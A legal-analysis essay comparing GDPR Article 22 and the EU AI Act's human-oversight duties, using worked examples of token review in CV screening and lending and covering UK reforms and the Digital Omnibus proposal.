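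Public authorities face further limits. In 2019 Italy's Council of State treated an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools like any other administrative act, and required full disclosure of the algorithm and adequate opportunities for human intervention and redress. In a case about detecting tax fraud, Slovakia's Constitutional Court held that the law needed additional safeguards for automated assessments by state agencies. These could include checking a system's error rate and telling people about assessments that affect them. *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that telling people about these assessments goes further than the GDPR's own rules on decisions outside Article 22.

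A rejected job applicant has no equivalent of the Consumer Credit Directive to rely on, so it can matter a great deal to her whether a recruiter was really involved in the decision.

### Sarra's argument

Claudio Sarra, whose standard for proving human involvement came up in connection with Uber, thinks the AI Act makes this problem worse. As Mike summarises his argument, it has three steps:

1. The AI Act requires competent people to oversee high-risk systems.
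2. Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.
3. An organisation that complies with the AI Act may therefore deprive people of human intervention and the right to contest a decision, leaving them with the narrower right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act.

Overseeing a system does not necessarily mean taking part in its individual decisions. A bank analyst who only watches the weekly refusal rates is overseeing the system, but the refusals remain solely automated. While the AI Act was still a proposal, the Future of Privacy Forum said that the required oversight tools would "not necessarily" bring a system outside Article 22, because they only make oversight possible.

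Token review doesn't remove Article 22's protections. If a recruiter confirms 4,800 rejections without reading the files, Article 22 still protects the applicants, and the employer has probably also breached the AI Act's requirement of effective oversight.

Sarra's argument does hold where the overseer reviews individual cases well. Suppose the provider's instructions call for a recruiter to examine each proposed rejection, and the recruiter spends ten minutes on every file. An applicant whose CV doesn't mention that she is about to finish a degree gets a real human decision, but nobody has to ask her about the degree before or after that decision. If the software had rejected her by itself under the contract exception, she could have told a human about the degree and contested the rejection.

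Where the AI Act's two-person check for remote biometric identification applies, it requires this kind of involvement, and a deployer can't replace it by monitoring the system from a distance. If both people carry out the check properly, the decision isn't solely automated, so in this case the Act does take the decision outside Article 22. Much police use of these systems falls under a separate data protection directive, which limits the practical effect on the GDPR.

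An organisation can obey both laws, so "conflict" is too strong a word. The AI Act says it doesn't affect the GDPR, and its preamble preserves people's rights concerning solely automated decisions. This doesn't help the applicant whose file the recruiter read, because she had no such right. But the employer is still free to give her ten days to respond to a human rejection, and an employer that already has a complaints procedure could do so at little expense.

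Sarra's proposed standard of a specific and demonstrable intervention would keep Article 22's protections for people whose reviewer can't be shown to have intervened. It wouldn't restore them for people whose reviewer documented the review well, and his argument is mainly about those people.

### What Article 86 offers instead

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so a recruiter's involvement doesn't defeat the right. But several conditions apply:

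- The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system with a use listed in Annex III. Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- EU or national law can restrict the right.
- It applies only so far as EU law doesn't already provide the same right elsewhere.

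Because of the last condition, Article 86 mainly matters for decisions that the GDPR's own right to an explanation doesn't cover. *Déjà vu?* (2025), an article comparing the two laws, concludes that Article 86 complements Article 22 despite their apparent similarity. That is fair as far as explanations go, but the applicant with the unfinished degree mainly needs someone to reconsider her application, and Article 86 gives her no right to that.

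The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act could still be awkward for an employer with token reviewers. Under the GDPR, the applicant learns how the software used her data. Under Article 86, she can also ask what part the software played in the procedure, and an honest answer would have to describe what the recruiter did with the software's recommendation. If the employer says staff confirm the recommendations, it has practically admitted that Article 22 applies. If it claims that a recruiter weighed her work experience, she can ask when the recruiter opened her file.

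Some people will have neither the Article 22 right nor the Article 86 right. The lender Svea Ekonomi's automatic age limit fell under Article 22, but such a simple rule may not count as AI. If an employee had genuinely considered each applicant, Article 22 would not have applied, and Article 86 might not have applied either. The Future of Privacy Forum also noted that the Commission's original list of high-risk uses left out systems that tax authorities use to look for fraud. If such a system flags a taxpayer and an official then properly examines the return, the taxpayer may have to rely on the general GDPR duties and national administrative law.

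### Guidance on how the two laws fit together

There is little official guidance on this problem. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor proposed requiring AI systems to comply with the GDPR before they could carry the CE mark and enter the European market. That would have linked the GDPR and the AI Act at the design stage, but it wouldn't have clarified how a bank clerk's review affects an applicant's rights.

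In 2025 the Board and the Commission announced that they were working on joint guidelines on the AI Act and data protection law. Under the Commission's 2026 draft on high-risk systems, human involvement doesn't take a use off the high-risk list. A bank that adds a clerk to review decisions may therefore fall outside Article 22 but would still have all its duties under the AI Act.

The two laws also require different risk assessments. The GDPR assessment covers data protection, while Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Mike cites a study by Rintamäki and colleagues that compared the requirements across all 27 member states and found that no national guidance on the GDPR assessment fully matched the AI Act's requirements. A bank could use either assessment to record that its clerk's review ends applicants' right to contest refusals,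 and what it offers them instead, though neither law's template is likely to require this.

Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws deal inadequately with the quality of oversight and with how overseers fit into an organisation's governance. This makes Sarra's problem harder to measure, because if the laws barely describe what a good reviewer is, nobody can say how many people lose Article 22 rights because one was involved.

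### The British approach

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and its rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by means of profiling. The UK text includes the word "meaningful", which the Article 29 Working Party had to read into the EU text. The phrase "in the taking of the decision" also makes it difficult to count later review by a complaints desk as meaningful involvement.

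The statute doesn't specify what makes involvement meaningful. The profiling factor suggests that a clerk who nearly always follows a score has a weaker claim to have made the decision. This somewhat resembles the Court of Justice's concern in SCHUFA with lenders that "draw strongly" on a score. The government can also make regulations declaring that certain kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful, so it could either accept or rule out a 15-second click.

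The larger change is that most solely automated decisions no longer need a special exception. A London bank can refuse applicants automatically on an ordinary legal basis, such as its legitimate interests, if it tells them about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rule still applies to significant decisions that use sensitive data. An insurer that uses health data in such a decision needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority.

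The ICO put its older guidance on Article 22 under review because of the Act. In that guidance, the ICO advised that the general data protection principles apply even when a human is involved in the decision. This advice should remain valid, since the Act doesn't exempt such decisions from those principles.

### The proposal to reword Article 22

The Commission's more modest Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would replace the "right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision with a statement that such decisions are allowed only on the three existing grounds (a contract, a law or explicit consent). That mostly confirms what the Court of Justice has already held. The main change is that a controller could rely on the contract ground even if a human could have made the same decision.

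Under the current text, a bank with capable loan officers has a poor argument that it *needs* software to decide alone, and dismissing them would strengthen that argument. The proposal would end this odd result by letting banks automate the decision whether or not they have such staff. The safeguards in Article 22(3) would still apply.

*EU Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued joint opinions on this proposal and on the separate one for the AI Act. *Kraj cookie bannera?*, an article in the Croatian business weekly Lider, says they warned that the Commission's new definition of personal data went beyond a technical amendment and could noticeably reduce protection. A narrower definition would also affect automated decisions, because Article 22 doesn't protect people whose data fall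 outside the definition.

The AI Act amendments have been law since July 2026, but the change to Article 22 has not been adopted. The member states seem to have dropped that change from their negotiating text, which they agreed although Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

Parliament could still support the Commission's version. Its members tabled 1,840 amendments, and Lider reports that the lead negotiators want the committees to vote before February 2027. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February.

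Another part of the package could matter more to people who suspect a token review. The proposal could let controllers refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. A study for the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports that the study found workers would have had more difficulty getting the information their claims depended on. Whatever wording Parliament chooses for Article 22, a driver who can't get the log of who opened his file will struggle to show that nobody read it.

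### Whether looser rules make token review less tempting

A controller uses token human review to avoid the legal requirements for automated decisions. If those requirements were lighter, the controller should have less reason to pretend that a human was meaningfully involved.

Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications a year. A proper review takes ten minutes per file, and a token approval takes 15 seconds. If the lender openly automates these decisions, 3 percent of the people it refuses contest the result, and each complaint takes half an hour to handle.

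| What the lender does | Staff time per year |
|---|---|
| Reviews every refusal properly | about 1,667 hours |
| Automates openly and handles 300 complaints | 150 hours |
| Has a clerk click "confirm" 10,000 times | about 42 hours |

If the law gives the lender no ground for automating, it must carry out proper review, and token review would save it about 1,625 hours. If the law allows open automation with safeguards, token review would save only 108 hours. Few lenders would risk a large fine for that, so looser rules probably make token review much less tempting, which is a reasonable argument for the British reform.

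Controllers still have some reason to pretend that a human made the decision, because the safeguards still depend on whether it is classified as solely automated. A company that wants to keep its scoring method secret may care more about avoiding explanations than about 108 hours of work. British controllers that use sensitive data also have nearly as much reason to pretend as before.

The people who lose out are those whose files somebody used to read. A lender that spent 1,667 hours on genuine review can now spend 150. The 300 people who complain get half an hour of attention each instead of ten minutes, but the other 9,700 get none, and some of them will have a good case without knowing it. In the experiments, reviewers missed many errors and sometimes introduced new ones, so the loss is real but smaller than these figures suggest.

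Legislators could further reduce the temptation to add a token reviewer by giving people the same safeguards whether or not a human took part, as the Consumer Credit Directive does for loans. A lender could then no longer avoid giving explanations by hiring someone to approve decisions without reviewing them. But it would also gain less from real review, because it might have to handle the 300 complaints on top of reading 10,000 files. Some lenders would probably stop reading the files. Applicants willing to contest a decision might be better off under such a rule, but those who would never complain could lose their only human check.

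## Judging rubber-stamp oversight under the AI Act

From December 2027, authorities will have to judge whether the people a bank or an employer appoints to oversee a high-risk system really oversee it. They will have no earlier decisions under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act to follow, but they can draw on years of guidance and rulings on token human review under Article 22 of the GDPR. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations take cues from the GDPR, which requires "meaningful" human involvement.

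The GDPR and the AI Act share a weakness. A 2025 Verfassungsblog post warns that their human safeguards, like those in the Digital Services Act, may provide the appearance of oversight without the substance. But a reviewer and an overseer can have quite different jobs, so a test designed for reviewers can give the wrong answer about an overseer.

### A classification and a duty

Under Article 22, a decision with only token human involvement counts as solely automated, which is lawful if an exception applies and the controller provides the safeguards. A bank that meets these conditions could have a clerk click "confirm" on every application without reviewing it and still not breach the article. Under the AI Act, however, ineffective oversight of a high-risk system is itself a breach, and neither a contract nor the applicant's consent excuses it.

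Article 22 also concerns one decision about one person, while Article 14 concerns a system in use. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarizes Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that a human be present. This summary is right about the product, but Article 26 still requires the deployer to appoint someone to oversee the system.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the two human roles to a gate and a switch. A recruiter is a gate if a rejection letter can't go out until she approves it, and a switch if it goes out after 48 hours unless she stops it. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a gate, and argue that the oversight in Article 14 is a kind of switch.

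The comparison fits the AI Act better than it fits Article 22. A clerk who approves every refusal without reading it is a gate, since no letter goes out without his click, but the decisions are still solely automated. Baum and Laux accept that a mandatory sign-off is a gate "however routine", and that being in the right position doesn't make someone's involvement meaningful. A switch can also be enough human involvement for Article 22. A recruiter who reads an applicant's file during the 48 hours and lets the rejection stand has arguably made a human decision about him, but she has made none about the applicants whose files she didn't open.

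The laws also differ in whom they hold responsible. Under Article 22 the controller is responsible for the decision, whatever the reason its review was only a token one. Under the AI Act, responsibility depends on that reason. If the clerk couldn't question a score because the screen showed only the result, the provider may have breached Article 14. If the screen showed enough information but the bank gave him only 15 seconds, the bank may have breached Article 26.

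The Future of Privacy Forum expected the deployer to be the GDPR controller while a system is in use, and the provider to be at most a processor, which handles data on the deployer's behalf. A provider can therefore be liable under the AI Act for a design that makes oversight impossible, without being responsible for any decision under GDPR Article 22. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that Article 14 of the AI Act places corresponding design duties on the provider even where the deployer organises the oversight.

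As a result, all four combinations are possible for a recruitment tool:

| | Nobody really decides the individual cases | Recruiters really decide each case |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the system works | An analyst watches rejection rates and can stop the software. Article 22 applies, but the organisation may meet its AI Act duties. | Recruiters decide the cases and an analyst watches the system. Article 22 doesn't apply, and the organisation probably meets its AI Act duties. |
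| Oversight of the system fails | A recruiter clicks "confirm" and nobody watches the system. Article 22 applies, and there is probably a breach of the AI Act. | Recruiters correct the errors they see, but nobody collects the corrections or can stop the software. Article 22 doesn't apply, but there is probably a breach of the AI Act. |

The analyst in the top left may be very good at her job, but she would fail any test for reviewers because she has never read a CV. The recruiters in the bottom right would pass it easily. Suppose an update makes the software treat foreign degrees as unfinished. Each recruiter who notices corrects the file in front of her, so her applicants get real human decisions. But nobody tells the provider or suspends the software's use, as Article 26 may require, and the fault continues for months.

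### What carries over

| Part of the Article 22 test | Matching duty in the AI Act | Does the reasoning carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Overseers can override the output and stop the system (Article 14), and the deployer gives them authority (Article 26) | Fully |
| Competence | Overseers can understand the system and interpret its output (Article 14), and have the necessary competence and training (Article 26) | Partly |
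| Information and time | The provider supplies suitable interface tools (Article 14), and the deployer gives the necessary support (Article 26) | Partly |
| Actual influence | People can effectively oversee the system, to prevent or minimise risks (Article 14) | Partly |
| Stage | Oversight takes place while the system is in use (Article 14) | No, apart from the two-person check for biometric identification |
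| Proof | The system records events (Article 12), and the deployer keeps logs and monitors the system (Article 26) | Partly |

The GDPR criterion of authority also applies fully under the AI Act, because formal permission alone achieves equally little in both settings. Staff at the Polish employment offices could correct the algorithm but were afraid to. An overseer can be just as afraid to use a stop button, especially if stopping the software delays a thousand applications. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) adds that people may hesitate to intervene because the system could later turn out to have been right.

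A technical inspection won't detect this fear. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes that assessors check whether a human can take control at any time, whether supervisors can intervene, and whether the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements. The Polish offices might well have passed all three checks, so an assessor would also need to know what happened to the last person who overrode the system.

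An overseer may also need authority over how a system is used, not only over individual cases. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual standardised British students' grades with an algorithm, and about 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Even if the group could have corrected any single student's grade, its oversight of the system would have been inadequate.

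Under both laws, a certificate is weak evidence of competence, but the knowledge required may differ between them. A reviewer has to be able to judge applicants. Someone who watches for a sudden rise in rejections needs some statistics and a good knowledge of the software's limits, and may have no hiring experience.

The cases on Article 22 can still help clarify what "training" means in Article 26. The Future of Privacy Forum concluded from the Portuguese proctoring case, among others, that people who make final decisions need clear instructions or training about when and why to follow a recommendation. It suggested that the AI Act should oblige deployers to tell these people about the abilities listed in Article 14(4). The final Act requires training but doesn't specify that it must cover these abilities, though an authority could reasonably expect it to.

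The need for information also carries over, but the information needed is different. Like the bank's clerk with his one-word screen, an analyst who sees only the daily total of rejections has too little information to oversee the software. She needs to see which groups it rejects and how often it is wrong. Baum and Laux also distinguish people who form their own view before comparing it with the machine's from people whose view depends on what the machine displays. A recruiter who reads only the passages that software has highlighted in a CV can decide the case, but she is poorly placed to notice what the software failed to highlight.

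Minutes per file matter only if the overseer reads files. For an analyst, the important measure is how quickly she can react. If the software sends 4,800 rejections overnight and she sees the figures at nine in the morning, pressing the stop button then won't prevent any of them.

The GDPR idea of actual influence carries over to the AI Act in one respect. An overseer who watches a sound system for a year without intervening isn't a rubber stamp, just as a reviewer who rightly agrees with the software isn't one. Baum and Laux explain that her watching serves a purpose because she would have prevented any defective output.

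But influence that is enough for Article 22 may not be enough for Article 14. Oversight under the AI Act is meant to reduce risks, whereas Article 22 doesn't require the human to improve the decision. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made human decisions but failed as a safeguard against discrimination. The EDPS, which says it isn't interpreting the law, defines effective oversight as involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". That definition is much closer to the purpose of Article 14 than to the wording of Article 22.

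The rules on stage don't carry over. Under Article 22 the human must act before the decision takes effect, and on that person's case. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, recall that the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI gave four examples of human oversight:

- a human must validate the rejection of an application for social security benefits before it takes effect
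- software rejects a credit card application, and a human can review the rejection afterwards
- a person in a driverless car can press a stop button
- the designers make the car stop by itself when visibility is too low for its sensors

A decision about an applicant would fall outside Article 22 only if a person reviewed the case before the decision was made. The AI Act doesn't prescribe any one form of oversight, so an authority shouldn't find a breach merely because the overseer acts later than that. Late oversight can still be ineffective where nobody can undo the harm, and an authority could object to it for that reason.

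The same kinds of evidence are useful under the GDPR and the AI Act. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the AI Act's recording duty and still be useless as evidence of effective oversight. An entry such as "score 41, reject, confirmed, 10:32" shows that someone clicked, but not whether they could have known the score was wrong.

Under the GDPR, a controller that can't show real review risks having its decisions treated as solely automated. The AI Act has no such category, so an authority has to find that the provider or the deployer breached a particular duty. Levitina points out that the Act doesn't explicitly require deployers to include their overseers in an accountability framework, and fears that the overseers' competence may exist only on paper.

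### One CV-screening system, three arrangements

An employer uses software that reads CVs, scores the applicants and proposes whom to reject. On a typical day it proposes 1,000 rejections. By the employer's own criteria 40 of them are wrong, for example because the software overlooked a required qualification. The system is high-risk, and the provider's instructions call for a person to examine each proposed rejection.

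In the first arrangement, a recruiter sees a list of 1,000 names and scores and clicks "confirm all". All 1,000 rejections are solely automated, so the employer needs an exception and owes every applicant the safeguards. The employer has also ignored the provider's instructions, so it has probably breached Article 26. The provider may be in trouble too, because it told customers to examine every file but built a button that lets them skip this, which makes the misuse very foreseeable. The provider would have a better defence if the employer had written its own script to confirm the rejections.

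In the second arrangement, a trained recruiter opens every file and can reverse any rejection. She has to get through 1,000 files in eight hours, which leaves 29 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Her involvement isn't necessarily token, because 29 seconds is enough to check whether an applicant has the driving licence the job requires, but she couldn't weigh ten years of work experience in that time. If she spends two minutes on each of the 100 most doubtful files, she has 19 seconds for each of the other 900. Those 100 applicants may well get a human decision, but most of the others probably don't. Article 22 can therefore apply to one applicant she rejects and not to another.

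The AI Act gives one answer for the whole arrangement. The recruiter has training and authority, but she lacks the "necessary support" because her schedule makes it impossible to follow the instructions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping at high volume. The EDPS advises deployers to presume that a system is automated where people rely heavily on its recommendations, and to oversee it as if it ran by itself. This isn't a legal test, but it is sensible advice for this employer, which would do better to monitor the software's overall results than to rely on those 29 seconds of review.

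Unlike the result under Article 22, the result under the AI Act also depends on the provider's instructions. If the instructions called only for someone to monitor rejection rates, the employer might comply by appointing an analyst to do that, no matter how hurried the recruiter was.

In the third arrangement, reviewers get written criteria and six minutes per file, and they record their own view before they see the software's. The employer mixes in test files with known errors. Each reviewer can handle 80 files a day, so the employer needs 13 reviewers instead of one. Suppose that, out of the 1,000 proposals, they reverse 25 wrong ones and 10 right ones, leaving 15 of the original mistakes. If the reviewers really considered every file, Article 22 applies to none of the applicants, including the 15 affected by the remaining mistakes.

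*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers document their reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and that organisations audit a sample of the agreements. Here there are 965 agreements a day, 15 of them mistaken. An auditor who re-reads 50 will find no mistakes almost half the time, so a clean result on one day is weak evidence that the reviewers made none. The employer would need several weeks of results to estimate how many mistakes its reviewers miss.

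The employer could still fail to oversee the system. Each reviewer sees fewer than 80 of the 1,000 files, so none is likely to notice that the software proposes rejection unusually often for people who took parental leave. Baum and Laux consider it a design problem when one person must both take part in the decisions and oversee the process. The simplest solution is probably to have a fourteenth employee look only at patterns across the files.

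Many employers won't pay for 14 people. If the contract exception applies, an employer could instead automate the rejections openly, provide the safeguards and keep the fourteenth employee. The provider's instructions would have to allow that, so the provider's choice of oversight measures could determine how many recruiters its customers need.

### Human intervention as part of governance

Lazcoz and de Hert would start with the employer's organisation rather than any single file. They argue that policymakers have treated human intervention too much as an individual right, and that it will not work without "human governance", meaning that the organisation must design, document and keep checking what its humans do.

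Lazcoz and de Hert start from the Commission's two original worries about automated decisions, that people would lose influence and that organisations would abdicate responsibility. A right to contest a decision addresses the first. They think lawyers usually forget the second, which they connect to the GDPR's accountability principle. On this view, human involvement is a measure the controller uses to keep control of its own decisions, and like any other measure, it needs evidence that it works.

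That evidence belongs in the data protection impact assessment, which the controller should keep up to date throughout the system's life. Lazcoz and de Hert believe that nobody can tell from one decision whether a reviewer suffers from automation bias. The assessment should examine her decisions as a group, along with the burdens and incentives she faces. If the reviewers add nothing, the controller should try dividing the work differently. Lazcoz and de Hert take one option from Binns, in which people consider individual circumstances while the software looks for patterns across cases. If nothing helps, the controller has to accept that its decisions are solely automated, so it needs an exception or must stop. It could also pass its findings to the provider, which may learn that nobody can oversee its product effectively.

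This suits the AI Act very well, because the Act concerns the system and the people around it. The final Act is also closer to their position than the 2021 proposal they were writing about. They noted that the proposal mentioned overseers' competence, training and authority in its preamble but didn't make users of AI responsible for them. Article 26 of the final Act makes users responsible for all three.

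Their approach has a limit under Article 22, which protects a person against a decision about that person. They reject Noto La Diega's view that one can assess meaningfulness only case by case, and they are right that a pattern is often the best evidence available. In the Uber case, however, the appeal court found for three drivers and against the fourth, although the same team had handled all four cases. A study of the whole team could have made each driver's claim more or less believable, but it would not have settled any of them.

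Levitina extends their work to the overseers themselves. She objects that organisations must assess their software's risks in detail, while the quality of the human overseers is largely taken for granted in the law. Overseers have their own biases and can distrust a good system or trust a bad one. She therefore wants deployers to set standards for overseers and continuously review their performance, much as they would monitor the software.

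Levitina would use the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act for this. The law firm DLA Piper says the assessment must already describe the deployer's internal governance, its complaint mechanisms and how it implements human oversight. Levitina would add detailed job descriptions, periodic assessments and ongoing training. She also wants overseers to be able to explain their interventions, get second opinions and report problems without retaliation.

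Regular assessment seems necessary to me because a reviewer who was careful in her first month may be confirming every output by her tenth. But Article 27 is a weak basis for it because it mainly covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of credit scoring and certain insurance systems. A private employer with a CV-screening tool may therefore not have to write an assessment. Levitina expects that, without a legal obligation, some deployers will do only the minimum.

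Her standards also include moral character, such as integrity and benevolence. These traits are desirable in anyone who makes decisions about other people, but an employer can't measure benevolence well, and a manager could use a vague standard to remove an overseer who stops the software too often. Assessing how overseers handle test cases would be safer. They should be protected from retaliation first, since a performance review can otherwise give them another reason to agree with the software.

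### Whether strict standards penalise accurate systems

One objection to this checking is that it could punish organisations for using good software. The more accurate a system is, the less a reviewer can contribute and the more she will resemble a rubber stamp. Lazcoz and de Hert's standard is open to this objection, because it treats human intervention as meaningful when the controller can demonstrate that its people contribute to lawful, fair and accurate processing.

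Suppose the same reviewer checks two systems that each make 1,000 decisions. She catches half of each system's errors but also reverses 1 percent of its correct decisions.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 2 |
| Errors she catches | 50 | 1 |
| Correct decisions she reverses | 9 | about 10 |
| Errors after review | 59 | about 11 |

The reviewer makes the weaker system more accurate but the stronger one less accurate. If the law required proof that a reviewer improves accuracy, only the first organisation could provide it, even though it gets 59 cases wrong and the second would get only two wrong without her. The second would have to employ a reviewer who makes its decisions less accurate, or buy worse software that she could improve on.

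This is a good argument against requiring reviewers to improve accuracy, as it was against minimum override rates. It is much weaker against the Article 22 test itself, because a reviewer can pass that test without reversing any decisions. If the organisation thinks she is useless, it can dismiss her and rely on an exception. If no exception applies, the law does disadvantage accurate software, but this is intended. Article 22 exists partly to let people influence decisions about themselves, which they may want even when the computer is usually right.

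The AI Act is more flexible, because Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks. With two errors in 1,000, the organisation might do better with an analyst and regular samples than with a person who reads every file. It still needs some oversight, because a system that was accurate last year may not be accurate after an update or when different people start to apply. Lazcoz and de Hert note that an accurate output can also violate fundamental rights. Software might correctly predict that applicants with young children will take more leave, but an employer still may not be allowed to reject them for it.

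Test files with planted errors are especially useful for very accurate systems. If the software makes two errors in 1,000 decisions, an overseer may go for weeks without seeing one, and nobody can tell from her ordinary work whether she would notice it. Planting ten errors would give the employer a rough idea of whether she notices them, without requiring her to reverse any correct decisions.

### The person nearest the failure

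In the second arrangement, suppose the recruiter wrongly confirms a rejection at file 730, late in the afternoon. The employer can correctly point out that she was trained, had authority to reverse the rejection and has her name on the decision, but it also gave her 29 seconds to review the file.

Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem a "moral crumple zone" in her article *Moral Crumple Zones*, which *Humanwashing* (2026) cites. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Green similarly warns that agencies and vendors can blame the human supervisor.

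The EDPS similarly writes that adding a human shouldn't serve to deflect accountability. Its account of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how misleading it can be to look only at the last person involved. The aircraft's software adjusted the stabiliser automatically and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots hesitated or struggled to override it, and two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. But the causes of the failed override were largely in place before the flights. The EDPS describes pilots with inadequate training and little insight into the software, and a manufacturer that had assumed they would handle whatever the software couldn't.

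In Article 22 cases, courts and authorities have mostly avoided blaming the reviewer. In the Portuguese proctoring case, the authority blamed the university, not its professors, for the missing criteria. Mike describes the software as only proposed at that stage. If that is right, the authority could fault the arrangement before any professor had wrongly accused a student. In the Uber case, the appeal court didn't need to find that any particular employee in Kraków had been careless.

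This follows from the structure of the GDPR, which makes the controller responsible for the decision. A reviewer's failure to review is no defence, because it makes the decision solely automated. An employer that blames its recruiter for confirming files without reading them has therefore admitted that Article 22 applies to those decisions. The employer also largely controls the conditions for a real review, which a recruiter can't create without its support. Mike cites Metikoš and Ausloos for the view that a reviewer must be able to understand the output, have the power to hear the person concerned and be in a position to reach a different conclusion.

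Sometimes the reviewer is at fault. Suppose an employer provides criteria, six minutes per file and regular tests, but one reviewer invents her case notes. It would be unfair to treat that employer like the one with the "confirm all" button. The rejections she didn't read are still solely automated, and the applicants still have their rights. But the employer's precautions should count in its favour when an authority decides on a fine, and the employer can discipline the reviewer under employment law.

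This reasoning carries over to the AI Act almost unchanged, because Articles 14 and 26 impose duties on providers and deployers rather than on the overseer. Under the Act, however, the employer can blame the provider's screen as well as the recruiter, and the provider can blame the employer's schedule. An authority investigating the mistake at file 730 should therefore first obtain the provider's instructions and the recruiter's daily target. If the instructions require a proper examination and the target allows 29 seconds per file, the authority can find a breach by the employer without deciding whether the recruiter was careless.
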